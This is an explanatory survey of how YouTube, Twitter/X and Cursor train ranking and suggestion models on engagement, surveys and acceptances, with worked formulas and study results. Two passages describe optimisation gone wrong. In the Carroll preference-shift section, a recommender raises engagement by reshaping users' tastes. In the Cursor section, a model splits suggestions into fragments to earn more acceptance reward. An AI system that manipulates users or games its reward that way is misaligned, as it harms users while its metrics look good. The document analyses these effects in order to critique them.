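According to the 2021 account, views immediately dropped by 20%. YouTube said in 2012 that total viewing time had immediately gone up, but a report that year by the news site Softpedia said it had fallen along with views. Softpedia also reported that the average time per video had risen from 3.39 minutes in January to 3.95, an increase of 17%. Combined with a 20% drop in views, that increase implies that total viewing time fell by about 7%. The figures may cover different periods or count views differently, so they don't prove YouTube wrong, but its claim of an immediate increase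 is hard to check.

YouTube later said watch time had grown by 50% a year since the switch, according to Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy*. This growth is weak evidence for the new signal, because a young and popular site might have grown quickly anyway.

YouTube took longer viewing as a sign that people were happier with what they found, and noted that it also meant more opportunities for revenue. Inferring happiness from viewing time is risky because, as Kleinberg and colleagues argued, sessions also grow longer when videos are merely hard to stop watching.

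Creators adapted to watch time too. Some shortened their videos so that more viewers would reach the end, and others lengthened theirs to gain more minutes of viewing. YouTube told them neither tactic was likely to work.

### Predicting watch time with a click model

To rank videos by watch time, a system has to predict how long someone will watch each one. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington, Adams and Sargin, 2016) describes a system in which one model picks candidate videos from the whole collection and another ranks them. The ranking model predicts watch time with an adapted form of logistic regression, a standard method for predicting clicks.

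An ordinary click predictor gives each showing of a video a score *s* and converts it into a probability of a click, *p*, where the odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), equal e^*s*. Training adjusts the scores to fit the clicks in the log. YouTube's version weights each clicked showing by the time watched and gives each unclicked showing a weight of 1. *Predicting Watch Time like YouTube via Weighted Logistic Regression*, a blog post, explains why this weighting works.

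Take *N* showings that look the same to the model. Viewers clicked on *k* of them and watched for a total of *T* minutes. Training then looks for the *p* that maximises

*T* ln *p* + (*N* − *k*) ln(1 − *p*)

At the maximum, the derivative is zero, so *T*/*p* = (*N* − *k*)/(1 − *p*). Rearranging gives

e^*s* = *p*/(1 − *p*) = *T*/(*N* − *k*)

The average watch time per showing, counting unclicked showings as zero, is *m* = *T*/*N*, and the click rate is *c* = *k*/*N*. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by *N* gives

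e^*s* = *m*/(1 − *c*)

If people click only a small share of what they see, 1 − *c* is close to 1, so e^*s* is close to the expected watch time. The model still has the form of a click predictor, but its odds estimate watch time in minutes.

Here is how two videos might compare:

| | Misleading title | Accurate title |
|---|---|---|
| Showings | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Clicks | 100 | 40 |
| Average time watched after a click | 0.5 minutes | 6 minutes |
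| Odds learned by an ordinary click predictor | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Odds learned with watch-time weights | 0.056 | 0.25 |
| Actual watch time per showing | 0.05 minutes | 0.24 minutes |

The ordinary predictor ranks the misleading title higher, while the weighted one ranks the accurate title higher by a wide margin. The weighted predictor's estimates are slightly too high, by 11% for the first video and 4% for the second. The error grows with the click rate, and the estimate for a video that half of viewers clicked would be double the true value. Adding an unclicked example of weight 1 for every clicked showing would remove the error by making the odds exactly *T*/*N*.

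The weights also give a lot of influence to anyone who leaves a video running. Someone who falls asleep during a three-hour video adds 180 minutes, as much as 30 people who each watch for six minutes.

### Why watch time wasn't enough

Watch time exposes misleading titles because viewers leave when they realize they've been misled. It is much less effective at identifying videos that people finish but regret watching. YouTube's 2021 account gives the example of staying up late watching random videos instead of learning a language. A viewer may also sit through a video waiting for a payoff that never comes.

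By 2019, critics were blaming watch time for rewarding outlandish videos. Fortune (2019) reported that YouTube was working with new measures of quality, but the company declined to discuss them or to say whether it had abandoned watch time.

In *Recommending What Video to Watch Next*, Zhao, Hong and colleagues at Google (2019) observed that no single behaviour reflects what a video is worth to a user. Their system predicts several, including clicks and viewing time as signs of engagement, and likes and shares as signs of satisfaction, then combines the predictions into a single score. The model contains several small networks, called experts, and each prediction uses its own mixture of them. Predictions of clicks and likes can therefore share what they have in common and still differ where the two behaviours conflict.

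The combined score requires a decision about how much a like should count relative to a minute of viewing, and that can't be determined from the logs. A company that cares mostly about viewing time could build the same system and give satisfaction hardly any weight. The Mozilla Foundation, which has campaigned for changes to YouTube's recommendations, cites a 2019 paper by Google engineers in arguing that the company still puts engagement ahead of people's well-being. The design is compatible with both that charge and YouTube's claim to care about satisfaction, since the weights could favor either.

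### Predicting answers to surveys

YouTube also surveys viewers, asking them to rate a video they have watched from one to five stars. It counts only the time spent watching videos rated four or five stars as "valued watchtime". Few views have a survey response, so YouTube uses the responses it has to train a model that predicts how other viewers would have rated the videos they watched. It keeps some responses out of the training data to check the predictions.

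Suppose the system predicts that someone will watch video A for 5 minutes and video B for 4, with a 40% chance of a high rating for A and a 70% chance for B. Multiplying each video's watch time by its chance of a high rating gives 2.0 valued minutes for A and 2.8 for B, so B should rank first despite its shorter watch time. This is the simplest way to combine the predictions, but YouTube says it has no set formula and that the importance of each signal varies from person to person.

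The check with held-back answers can't detect bias in who responds, because those answers also come from people who chose to respond. If 600 of 1,000 viewers liked a video, and 10% of them answer the survey but only 2% of the other 400 do, YouTube gets 60 good ratings and 8 bad ones. A model trained on these would predict that 88% of viewers liked the video, when the true figure is 60%, and the held-back answers would not reveal the error. The correction used for position bias could help by giving more weight to answers from people who rarely respond, but only if YouTube knew how likely each kind of viewer was to answer. YouTube's account doesn't mention such a correction.

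Even perfect predictions would measure only approval, and YouTube acknowledges that someone may be very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat. For news and information, it therefore lets trained human raters overrule user signals. The raters assess how accurate and trustworthy videos are, and a model extends their assessments to the rest of the site. In 2019, YouTube began demoting what it calls borderline content, such as conspiracy theories that don't quite break its rules. In the US, recommendation-driven viewing of such videos from channels people didn't subscribe to fell by 70%. The drop suggests that demotion reduced viewing, but it is little evidence of whether viewers were better informed.

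The raters' judgment and watch time sometimes agree. When YouTube demoted salacious and tabloid-style videos, total watch time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months, compared with leaving those videos alone. Some videos may hold people's attention for an evening but make them less likely to come back.

### What YouTube said in 2025 and 2026

In December 2025, YouTube began letting creators test different titles for the same video, as they could already do with thumbnails. According to PPC Land, YouTube picks the winner by watch time per impression, where an impression is one showing of the video. Covington and colleagues' model estimates the same quantity. The title with the most clicks can lose if people leave quickly, although an exaggerated title can still win if they stay.

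Todd Beaupré, who runs growth and discovery at YouTube, said in a company interview in September 2026 that the recommendation system's goal was long-term value to the user. YouTube judges this by whether people return and feel that the site was worth their time. He said that no single measure was good enough, and that surveys helped separate satisfaction from time spent. The weight given to each signal varies even for the same person. Time spent may be more informative on a television, while a like or dislike may be more informative on a phone, where it takes less effort to give one.

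He also gave an example of how misleading an ignored recommendation can be. With a viewer's permission, YouTube's staff looked into why that person seemed to be missing a creator's new videos. The logs showed that YouTube had recommended them 19 times, but the viewer hadn't noticed. A system that counted those showings as rejections would have wrongly learned that the viewer didn't want the videos. But viewers also complain in surveys about seeing the same recommendations too often. YouTube tried a limit of eight showings per video, but found that people sometimes click on a video after more than eight showings.

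Beaupré gave no figures for how well the surveys work or how much weight they carry, and the interviewer was a YouTube employee. In June 2026, YouTube also replaced the dislike button on Shorts, its short vertical videos, with a heart, which removed an easy way for viewers to complain. Since August, a video's public view count has included everyone who sees its first frame, though YouTube still pays creators by a stricter count.

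### Whether recommendations change what people want

Some creators believe that YouTube pushes people towards longer videos. Beaupré thinks the system is instead responding to viewers, who want longer videos when they watch on televisions. PPC Land points out that YouTube reduced the space for long videos on its home page in late 2025, and that outsiders can't separate what viewers want from what the design encourages.

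A recommender may even create some of the demand that it measures. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, give this argument a mathematical form. They represent a user's tastes at step *t* as a list of numbers *u*ₜ, and the item the user chooses as a list *x*ₜ. The user's engagement with the item is *u*ₜ · *x*ₜ, the sum of the products of matching numbers. A recommender that plans ahead over *n* steps tries to maximise

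*u*₁ · *x*₁ + *u*₂ · *x*₂ + … + *u*ₙ · *x*ₙ

But a user's later tastes depend partly on what the recommender showed earlier. The recommender can therefore raise the total either by finding items that suit the user or by changing the user's tastes into ones that are easier to satisfy, and the formula counts both the same way.

Suppose someone gets 0.6 units of engagement from every cookery video. A political rant gives only 0.3 at first, but each one watched raises the value of the next by 0.2, up to a maximum of 0.9. A myopic recommender, which considers only the next video, will choose cookery every time and collect 6.0 units over ten videos. One that plans ten videos ahead will choose rants, because 0.3 + 0.5 + 0.7 + 7 × 0.9 = 7.8. Those ten rants are worth only 3.0 by the tastes the person started with. Watching them changes those tastes, so later viewing data would appear to confirm a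 prediction that the person would enjoy rants, even though it was wrong at the start.

Carroll and colleagues tested the idea on simulated users, whose tastes they could observe directly. They measured engagement by the tastes users had at the time, by the tastes they started with, and by those they would have developed if they had seen random recommendations:

| Recommender | Tastes at the time | Starting tastes | Tastes after random recommendations |
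|---|---|---|---|
| Considers only the next item | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Plans ahead | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Plans ahead, with a penalty for changing tastes | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The recommender that planned ahead got the most engagement, and left users watching things they would originally have found worthless. The myopic one shifted tastes in the same direction, though less. A recommender trained on all three measures stayed much closer to what users originally wanted. It got 30% less engagement than the unpenalised planner and about 8% less than the myopic recommender, though the paper describes the loss as slight.

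These results show that the incentive can exist, but they don't show that YouTube acts on it. Carroll and colleagues built a setting that rewards changing people's tastes, and they took their model of how tastes change from economic theory. Their penalty also doesn't distinguish manipulation from a welcome discovery, such as a new interest in jazz. Still, the argument raises a problem for YouTube's stated goal of long-term value, because planning further ahead lets a system account for regret that keeps people away but also strengthens the incentive to change what people like.

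### Experiments with YouTube viewers

Researchers have looked for such changes mainly in politics, because of fears that YouTube was radicalising its users. For *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran four experiments with 8,883 Americans in total. They built a copy of YouTube's interface and filled it with real videos about gun control or the minimum wage.

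In the first three experiments, people watched an opening video and then chose the next from four recommendations, up to five videos in all. For one group, three of the four recommendations took the same side as the video they had just watched. The other group got two from each side. People answered questions about the issue a week before watching and again right after, and the researchers converted their answers into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative).

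The slanted recommendations affected both what people chose and how long they watched. They raised the share of liberal videos chosen by 6 percentage points among liberals and lowered it by 12 among conservatives. Choosing at random would have produced a difference of about 12 points, so much of this effect may come from which videos were offered. In one experiment, moderates who started with a liberal video watched for 7.3 minutes longer with slanted recommendations, a large increase given the average session of 23 minutes. In another, moderates who started with a conservative video watched for 4.9 minutes less.

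Opinions barely moved. Most differences were too small to distinguish from zero, although the first three experiments could reliably detect shifts of 0.02 to 0.04 on the scale. The two exceptions were in the third experiment, where slanted recommendations made conservatives 0.03 more conservative and moderates who began with a conservative video 0.05 more conservative.

The fourth experiment tested the "rabbit hole" theory that recommendations lead people to more and more extreme videos. The 1,032 participants watched a fixed series of videos that either became more extreme or didn't, and this made no detectable difference to their opinions. For moderates, it mattered more whether the series was liberal or conservative. The researchers also found that extreme videos on YouTube led to slightly more moderate recommendations.

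Twenty-three minutes may be too short to change anyone's politics, and Liu and colleagues don't rule out effects over months or in small, susceptible groups. The recommendations in their experiments didn't adapt to each person's history, which left out much of the feedback loop. YouTube had also changed its recommendations in 2019, so earlier versions may have had stronger effects.

Yu, Haroon and colleagues (2024), in *Nudging recommendation algorithms increases news consumption and diversity on YouTube*, studied the real site for longer. They had 2,142 frequent users install a browser extension for a month. After a week of recording, the extension played news videos in a hidden tab for one group for two weeks, using 39 channels that experts had rated reliable and politically balanced. YouTube's records then showed an interest in news that these users hadn't expressed. A second group saw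 a banner about the benefits of following the news, and a third saw no change.

The false signals led YouTube to recommend more news to the first group, and people watched more of it, even after the extension had stopped playing the videos. The banner had no observable effect. Recommendations influenced what people watched more strongly than their viewing influenced later recommendations, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the system merely follows demand. But the extra news had no effect on political participation, beliefs about true and false claims, or hostility towards the other party, and people used YouTube as much as before.

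Both experiments found that recommendations change what people watch more readily than what they think. Neither directly tested Carroll and colleagues' claim, which is about tastes. Someone can develop a taste for political videos without changing their opinion on the minimum wage. To detect a change in tastes, researchers would need to give groups different recommendations for a long time, then offer everyone the same choices and see whether the groups chose differently.

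A field experiment on another video platform suggests that short studies with fixed recommendations could miss effects that arise when the recommender adapts. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a week-long campaign that altered at most one in 400 of the videos shown to each user. Total use rose by about 2% and night-time use by nearly 15%, and engagement remained higher for several weeks. The paper attributes this to the recommender adapting to the change, which altered many more recommendations than the campaign itself had.

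## Twitter: engagement against stated preference

YouTube surveys its viewers but has published little about how often their answers conflict with what they watch. On Twitter, outsiders could check for such conflicts because the site let users choose between two feeds. One ranked posts mainly by predicted engagement, and the other showed the newest posts from accounts the user followed. In February 2023, a few months before Twitter changed its name to X, Milli, Carroll and colleagues asked 806 people about the posts in both feeds (*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, 2025).

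### Comparing two feeds

The researchers recruited participants through CloudResearch Connect, a website that pays people to complete tasks. Participants had to be adults in the United States who used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. They earned $10 for about half an hour's work and could take part up to four times. They completed 1,730 surveys that passed attention checks.

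A browser extension copied the first ten posts from each participant's engagement feed, covering the screen so that the participant couldn't read them yet. At the same time, the researchers requested the ten newest posts from accounts the participant followed. The researchers left out ads, and participants then rated all the posts in random order.

The newest-first feed depends on whom a person follows, so comparing it with the algorithm's feed shows what the algorithm adds to that choice. In April 2023, the algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement, such as replying to a post, reposting it or staying on it for at least two minutes.

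For every post, participants judged how angry, anxious, happy or sad the author was, and how the post made them feel. If a post was about a political or social issue, they also said which way it leaned, whether its author was hostile towards the other side, and whether it changed how they felt about people on the left and right. Finally, they said whether they wanted to see posts like it, choosing "yes", "indifferent" or "no".

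### What the engagement feed contained

The political posts in the engagement feed were angrier and more hostile, and participants wanted fewer of them:

| | Newest first | Engagement |
|---|---|---|
| Political posts expressing anger | 52% | 62% |
| Political posts hostile to the other side | 37% | 44% |
| Political posts the reader wanted | 60% | 56% |
| Political posts the reader didn't want | 16% | 22% |
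| All posts the reader wanted | 63% | 65% |
| All posts the reader didn't want | 13% | 13% |

For posts in general, the engagement feed did slightly better than the newest-first feed at giving people what they said they wanted. It did worse only on political posts. Its posts made readers both angrier and happier. The researchers had expected a company trying to bring users back to favour posts that made users feel good and avoid those that upset them.

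Participants' own politics could have affected how they judged a post's tone, but ratings from the language model GPT-4 were similar to theirs for anger, political leaning and hostility. The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey. They also rated posts one by one, which is different from scrolling past them.

Factors other than predicted engagement may have shaped the feed. Milli and colleagues found 1,387 posts by Elon Musk, Twitter's owner, in the engagement feeds, about 8% of the total, and only 151 in the newest-first feeds. No other account gained more than 144 posts. During the study, the news site Platformer reported that Twitter had added code to boost Musk's posts, which he denied.

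### Ranking by stated preference

The researchers then simulated a feed based on what users said they wanted. They scored each post 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", then selected each person's ten highest-scoring posts from both feeds, breaking ties at random. In another version, they broke ties against hostile political posts.

The table shows how much each feed differed from the newest-first feed, in standard deviations. A difference of 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium.

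| | Engagement | Stated preference | Stated preference, hostile posts lose ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by authors | +0.47 | +0.11 | −0.06 |
| Hostility to the other side | +0.24 | +0.05 | −0.25 |
| Strength of political leaning | +0.24 | +0.04 | −0.17 |
| Readers' happiness | +0.12 | +0.44 | +0.49 |
| Readers' feelings about their opponents | −0.17 | −0.10 | +0.05 |

Ranking by stated preference removed most of the extra anger and hostility. Hostility fell almost entirely because the feed contained fewer attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the reader's opponents remained about as common as in the engagement feed. The feed also contained fewer posts from the other side, and it didn't significantly improve how readers felt about their opponents compared with engagement ranking. People may ask for a feed that is more pleasant to read but also more one-sided.

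The version that broke ties against hostile posts avoided much of this problem, and readers wanted its posts just as much. This was possible because people approved of most posts. With about 18 different posts per person and an approval rate of 64%, a typical participant wanted about 11 posts for ten places. Stated preferences therefore often didn't settle which posts to show, so the researchers could use a different goal to choose among them.

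This simulation was simpler than a real feed because the researchers already knew each person's answers, whereas a platform would have to predict most of them. The researchers also had few posts to choose from, and Twitter had selected about half of those for engagement. Users might welcome polite posts from political opponents if a feed could find enough of them.

### When more engagement means less benefit

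In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, a person's impulsive side can keep them scrolling after their reflective side has had enough, which is one possible explanation for why engagement and stated preference differ. The model also gives formulas for how long a session lasts and how much the person gains from it.

Let *v* be the average value of a post while the reflective side is still interested, and *W* the value of what the person could be doing instead. As before, *q* is the chance that the reflective side stays interested after each post, and *p* is the chance that a post hooks the impulsive side. The reflective side stays interested for 1/(1 − *q*) posts on average and gains *v* − *W* from each. The impulsive side then continues for another *p*/(1 − *p*) posts on average, each of which costs the person *W* in lost time. This gives

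posts viewed = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

net benefit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

The reflective side decides whether to open the app at all, and does so only if it expects a benefit.

Suppose *v* is 2 and *W* is 1. The platform starts with a feed that never hooks anyone, then tries different changes:

| Feed | *q* | *p* | Posts viewed | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.80 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
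| Holds the reflective side's interest longer | 0.89 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Hooks the impulsive side | 0.80 | 0.80 | 9 | 1 |
| Hooks it even more | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |

The second and third feeds both increase sessions from five posts to nine, but one nearly doubles the user's benefit and the other removes most of it. They would look equally good in an A/B test that measured only session length. With the last feed, a session would last 14 posts and leave the user worse off, so the user stops using the app. If the platform changed only *p* to maximise session length, it would set *p* to about 0.83, where sessions would average ten posts and the user's benefit would be zero.

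Engagement can also mislead when nothing appeals to the impulsive side. Someone who needs to fix a tap may watch ten short videos because each explains only one step, when one good video would have been enough. In the formula, *q* rises while *v* falls. With *q* at 0.9, *v* at 1.3 and *p* at zero, the person views ten posts but gains only 3, compared with 5 from the original feed.

Engagement is a good guide to what users value when very little of the content is hard to resist and all of it is about equally valuable. Neither condition seems likely to hold on a site that mixes breaking news, jokes and political arguments. But removing everything that is hard to resist could also harm users, because some of it may be valuable.

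A platform can look for other evidence of whether longer use benefits people. If sessions get longer while fewer people visit, the feed may be hooking people without benefiting them. If many users leave when the app suggests a break, they probably already wanted, on reflection, to stop. Surveys can test whether people are more satisfied after longer sessions, even when there are too few responses to rank every post.

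These tests depend on the model's assumption that people can predict how much they will benefit from a visit. Someone who underestimates how easily they get hooked may keep returning to a feed that leaves them worse off. The Twitter audit didn't measure *p* or *q*, so its results are consistent with the model but don't confirm it.

### The case for engagement

Platforms have practical reasons to rely on engagement. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarises a workshop of 18 specialists from universities, an institute and technology companies, including people from seven large platforms. Its evidence includes published studies, leaked company documents and unpublished experience, the last of which is hard for outsiders to check.

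In the companies' long-term experiments, people with newest-first feeds spent much less time on the platform and were less likely to keep coming back. On Twitter, these users saw about 38% fewer posts a day. When Facebook and Instagram gave some users a roughly newest-first feed in 2020, time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, lower return rates are better evidence of a worse feed than shorter sessions are. But the companies' usual feeds also include quality scores and other adjustments, so these experiments don't isolate the effect of engagement ranking.

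Newest-first feeds favour accounts that post often, so they aren't neutral either. In the Twitter audit, the news agency Reuters appeared 532 times in the newest-first feeds and only 14 times in the engagement feeds. In the 2020 experiments, newest-first feeds had 70% more posts from untrustworthy sources on Facebook and 20% more on Instagram.

Like YouTube, other platforms have to predict most survey answers, and one reported that its predictions typically correlated at only about 0.2 with the actual answers.

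Survey answers also depend on how the question is worded. People often answer differently when asked whether a post makes them angry than when asked whether it would make other people angry. Some may not want to admit that they enjoy angry posts, or may give the answer they think the researchers want. Several platforms also found that most people choose 4 or 5 on a five-point scale, which makes it hard to distinguish good posts from excellent ones.

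People can also state their preferences through buttons such as "show me less of this", but on most platforms only a few percent of users do. Default settings can matter more than preferences. According to an internal Meta document, 0.72% of people hid the number of likes on posts when they had to turn the option on, but 35% left it hidden when that was the default.

### What platforms learned from other signals

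Despite these problems, Cunningham and colleagues conclude that platforms can do better by combining engagement with other signals. One is a post's quality score, which is the same for every viewer. It may come from trained raters, a model that imitates them, or simple rules for spotting spam.

Using quality scores in ranking can reduce engagement at first and increase it later. Facebook removed some of these scores, including those that demoted clickbait and pages full of ads, from the ranking for a random group of users. After a month, the group was more active than other users by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts. After two years, it was less active. When YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but eventually rose. A typical product test lasts one or two weeks, so it could lead a company to reject a change that would eventually bring more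 people back.

Predicted survey answers can also improve ranking. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook ranked political posts by whether it predicted people would consider them worth their time, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. Several platforms also reported that predicted survey answers were associated with people returning, but this depended on how the survey questions were worded, and there was no clear public evidence for it.

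Even rare complaints can be useful. On Facebook, negative reactions were about 0.5% as common as positive ones. But when the company used the negative reactions to predict which posts people would dislike, the share of inflammatory posts that spread widely fell by 8% to 10%. Users also said the posts they saw were more worthwhile. A platform that relies on complaints has to guard against organised groups that report posts just to suppress them.

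Workshop participants considered long comments and bookmarks better signs of lasting value than short comments or views. Engagement from a politically diverse audience also tends to indicate quality. An internal Facebook study found that comments popular with people of different political views were more respectful than those popular with only one side. A system that favours such comments could reduce the one-sidedness that Milli and colleagues found when they ranked posts by stated preference.

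It is much harder to show that any of these changes improve people's lives. Ranking changes typically shift broad measures such as well-being and political polarisation by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. In 2018, Facebook surveyed 100,000 people about a major change meant to encourage meaningful conversations, and found no effect on general well-being. Such experiments can miss society-wide effects, since changing the feed also changes what people and news organisations choose to post.

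### Experiments on X

The Twitter audit measured people's reactions to individual posts, but it couldn't show how the feed affected them over time. To test this, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned 4,965 active US users to the algorithmic or newest-first feed for about seven weeks in 2023 (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026).

People who switched from the newest-first feed to the algorithmic feed became more active on the site and more conservative on some issues. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans considered important, such as inflation and immigration, and 5.5 points more likely to consider the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. The researchers found no effect on which party people identified with.

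Switching the algorithm off had little effect on people's views. Gauthier and colleagues say this is partly because users kept following the conservative activists the algorithm had led them to follow, even after returning to the newest-first feed. This may help explain why earlier experiments on other platforms found so little effect. Nature Asia points out that those experiments couldn't show whether the algorithm had influenced people's views before the experiments began.

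Given this result, the Twitter audit may have understated the algorithm's total effect. If the algorithm had already influenced whom participants followed, it had also partly shaped the newest-first feed used for comparison. X's owners also control the ranking, so neither study shows that learning from engagement necessarily makes a feed more conservative.

A later audit, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), suggests that the choice of engagement signal matters. It surveyed 715 US users about their values, such as tradition and caring for others, and used a language model to identify the values expressed in posts. Users tended to follow accounts that expressed values they shared (average correlation 0.30). But among posts from those accounts, the algorithm favoured those expressing values that conflicted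 with the user's own (correlation −0.15). The mismatch was larger for Democrats than for Republicans.

People mostly liked and reposted content that matched their values. Their replies showed almost no such pattern, and Democrats replied slightly more to content that conflicted with their values, probably because people often reply to argue. Epstein and colleagues note that X's algorithm can count a predicted reply up to 27 times as much as a predicted like.

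Suppose a feed ranks posts using only the predicted chances of a like and a reply, and gives replies 27 times the weight of likes. A post with a 10% chance of a like and a 0.2% chance of a reply scores 0.10 + 27 × 0.002, or about 0.15. A post with a 2% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply scores 0.02 + 27 × 0.01, or 0.29. The second post ranks higher, even though people are five times as likely to like the first. If users then reply to complain, the system learns to show them more posts of the same kind.

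The evidence for this feedback loop is still limited. The researchers analysed only 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people, and few were replies. They also didn't test the effect of changing the weights.

Other researchers have changed the order of posts. Milli and colleagues cite an experiment by Piccardi and colleagues that moved posts hostile to political opponents further down people's Twitter feeds. Users liked and shared posts as much as before. Northwestern University (2026) describes another experiment that compared a newest-first feed, an engagement feed modelled on those of X and Meta, and a feed that demoted toxic posts and people who posted extremely often. The third feed reduced exposure to toxic content without making the platform less enjoyable.

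*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) tested five alternative rankings with 9,386 users of X, Facebook and Reddit, who installed a browser extension. Four of the rankings were designed to reduce polarisation, and the fifth added news. The paper reports significant effects on polarisation, positive experiences and active time, and concludes that a platform can reduce polarisation without sacrificing engagement. The participants had agreed to install the extension and came from three platforms, so the results may not apply to X users in general.

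## Cursor: accepted and rejected code suggestions

Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, trains the model behind its Tab feature on programmers' decisions to accept or reject its suggestions. The model predicts the programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. Programmers usually have a particular task to finish, and any suggested code they accept becomes part of their work. By contrast, people scroll through social media for many reasons, so a like or a reply is weak evidence that the visit was worthwhile. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, written by company employees Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain in September 2025, describes how Cursor trains the model with reinforcement learning (RL), which makes a model more likely to repeat actions that earned a high reward.

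### What counts as a rejection

The Tab model runs whenever someone types a character or moves the cursor, handling more than 400 million requests a day. Pressing Tab clearly signals acceptance, but programmers rarely reject a suggestion so explicitly. In GitHub Copilot, a similar assistant, they reject one by continuing to type. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, which describes an open reimplementation of Cursor's method, records a rejection if the programmer makes another edit or doesn't press Tab within ten seconds. This rule also records a rejection when someone spends those ten seconds reading documentation and may not have looked at the suggestion.

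In *When to Show a Suggestion?* (2023), Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues had 21 programmers go back over 1,096 Copilot suggestions and label what they had been doing at the time, such as thinking or checking the code. A model that used only the log predicted acceptance correctly 62% of the time. Adding the labels raised this to 84%, so whether people accept a suggestion depends a lot on what they are doing when it appears, which the log doesn't record.

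Bad suggestions interrupt people, so the model also has to learn when to suggest nothing. Sometimes the code doesn't contain enough information to predict the next edit. In 2022, Copilot used a separate filter that calculated a score from 11 facts, such as the programming language and whether the programmer had accepted the previous suggestion. If the score was below 15%, Copilot showed nothing. Cursor instead trained the Tab model itself to avoid bad suggestions, because that model already had a detailed representation of the code.

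### A reward for staying silent

Suppose Cursor wants to show a suggestion only if the chance of acceptance is above some threshold *t*. It can give the model a reward of 1 − *t* for an accepted suggestion, −*t* for a rejected one, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the average reward for showing the suggestion is

*p*(1 − *t*) − (1 − *p*)*t* = *p* − *t*

This is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. The model therefore earns the most by showing suggestions above the threshold and staying silent otherwise. Cursor's example uses a threshold of 25%, so an accepted suggestion earns 0.75 and a rejected one costs 0.25:

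| Chance of acceptance | Reward from acceptances in 100 showings | Reward from rejections | Average per showing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.5 | −22.5 | −0.15 |
| 25% | 18.75 | −18.75 | 0 |
| 40% | 30 | −15 | 0.15 |

The model never has to state the probability of acceptance. Training only needs the rewards.

The best threshold depends on how much time a suggestion can save. Mozannar and colleagues worked this out from the time it takes to check a suggestion (*V*), to fix it after accepting it (*E*), and to write the code by hand (*W*). In a slightly simplified form, showing the suggestion takes *V* + *pE* + (1 − *p*)*W* on average, and hiding it takes *W*. Showing it saves time if

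*p* > *V*/(*W* − *E*)

If checking takes 3 seconds, fixing takes 4 and writing takes 16, the threshold is 3/(16 − 4), or 25%. A longer function might take 20 seconds to check, 40 to fix and 240 to write, so its threshold would be 10%. A short line that takes one second to check and two to type is worth showing only if the chance of acceptance is above 50%. A fixed threshold of 25% would therefore hide some useful long suggestions and show short ones that waste time.

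Mozannar and colleagues couldn't apply the formula directly, because they couldn't reliably predict from the log how long someone would spend checking a suggestion. Instead, they predicted whether a programmer would accept a suggestion, using data from 535 programmers at Microsoft. Their filter could have hidden about 25% of the suggestions shown, and programmers had rejected about 95% of the ones it would have hidden. The calculation used past data, so it doesn't show that programmers would have finished their work sooner. GitHub later used a minimal version of the filter in Copilot.

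A reward for each acceptance also encourages the model to split suggestions into pieces. For example, a block of code with a 40% chance of acceptance has an average reward of 0.15 with the 25% threshold. If the model offers only the first half, the chance of acceptance might be 60%, for an average reward of 0.35. Programmers who accept it then see the second half and accept that two thirds of the time, which adds 0.25 to the average. The total is 0.60, four times the reward for offering the whole block at once, although the programmer is no more likely to end up with the whole block.

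Mozannar and colleagues found signs of this bias in a model they trained to predict acceptance. They gave it correct solutions to 164 programming problems, cut off at every possible length. The complete solution would have been the most useful suggestion, but once the prompt included at least one line of code, the model gave its highest score to a fragment that ended within the first fifth of the solution in more than 60 problems. In at least 40 of them, the fragment was just the first token, which is a word or piece of a word. The bias may have come partly from the data, in which Copilot could have shown mostly short suggestions. Cursor's actual reward accounts for a suggestion's size and the further suggestions the model can show by jumping to other parts of the code.

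### Why the responses must be recent

Cursor updates the model with a policy gradient method. In standard notation, this changes the model in the direction

average of [reward × ∇ log π(action)]

Here π(action) is the model's probability of taking an action in a given situation, and ∇ log π(action) is the change to the model that most increases that probability. The average has to be over actions from the current model, because with actions from an earlier version, the formula can change the model in the wrong direction.

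Suppose the model has two possible suggestions for the same place. Programmers accept A 30% of the time and B 40% of the time, so with the 25% threshold the average reward is 0.05 for A and 0.15 for B. The first version of the model shows A in 900 of 1,000 cases and B in the other 100, so A collects more reward in total, 45 compared with 15. The formula compensates by giving more weight to rewards for rarer suggestions. Each unit of reward for B moves the model 0.9 towards B, while each unit for A moves it only 0.1 towards A. Overall, the model moves 15 × 0.9 − 45 × 0.1 = 9 towards B, the better suggestion.

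After several updates, the model shows A and B equally often, so a unit of reward now counts 0.5 for either one. The old log still contains nine times as many showings of A:

| Model to update | Source of the 1,000 responses | Total reward for A | Total reward for B | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shows B 10% of the time | Same model | 45 | 15 | 9 towards B |
| Shows B 50% of the time | Earlier model | 45 | 15 | 15 towards A |
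| Shows B 50% of the time | Same model | 25 | 75 | 25 towards B |

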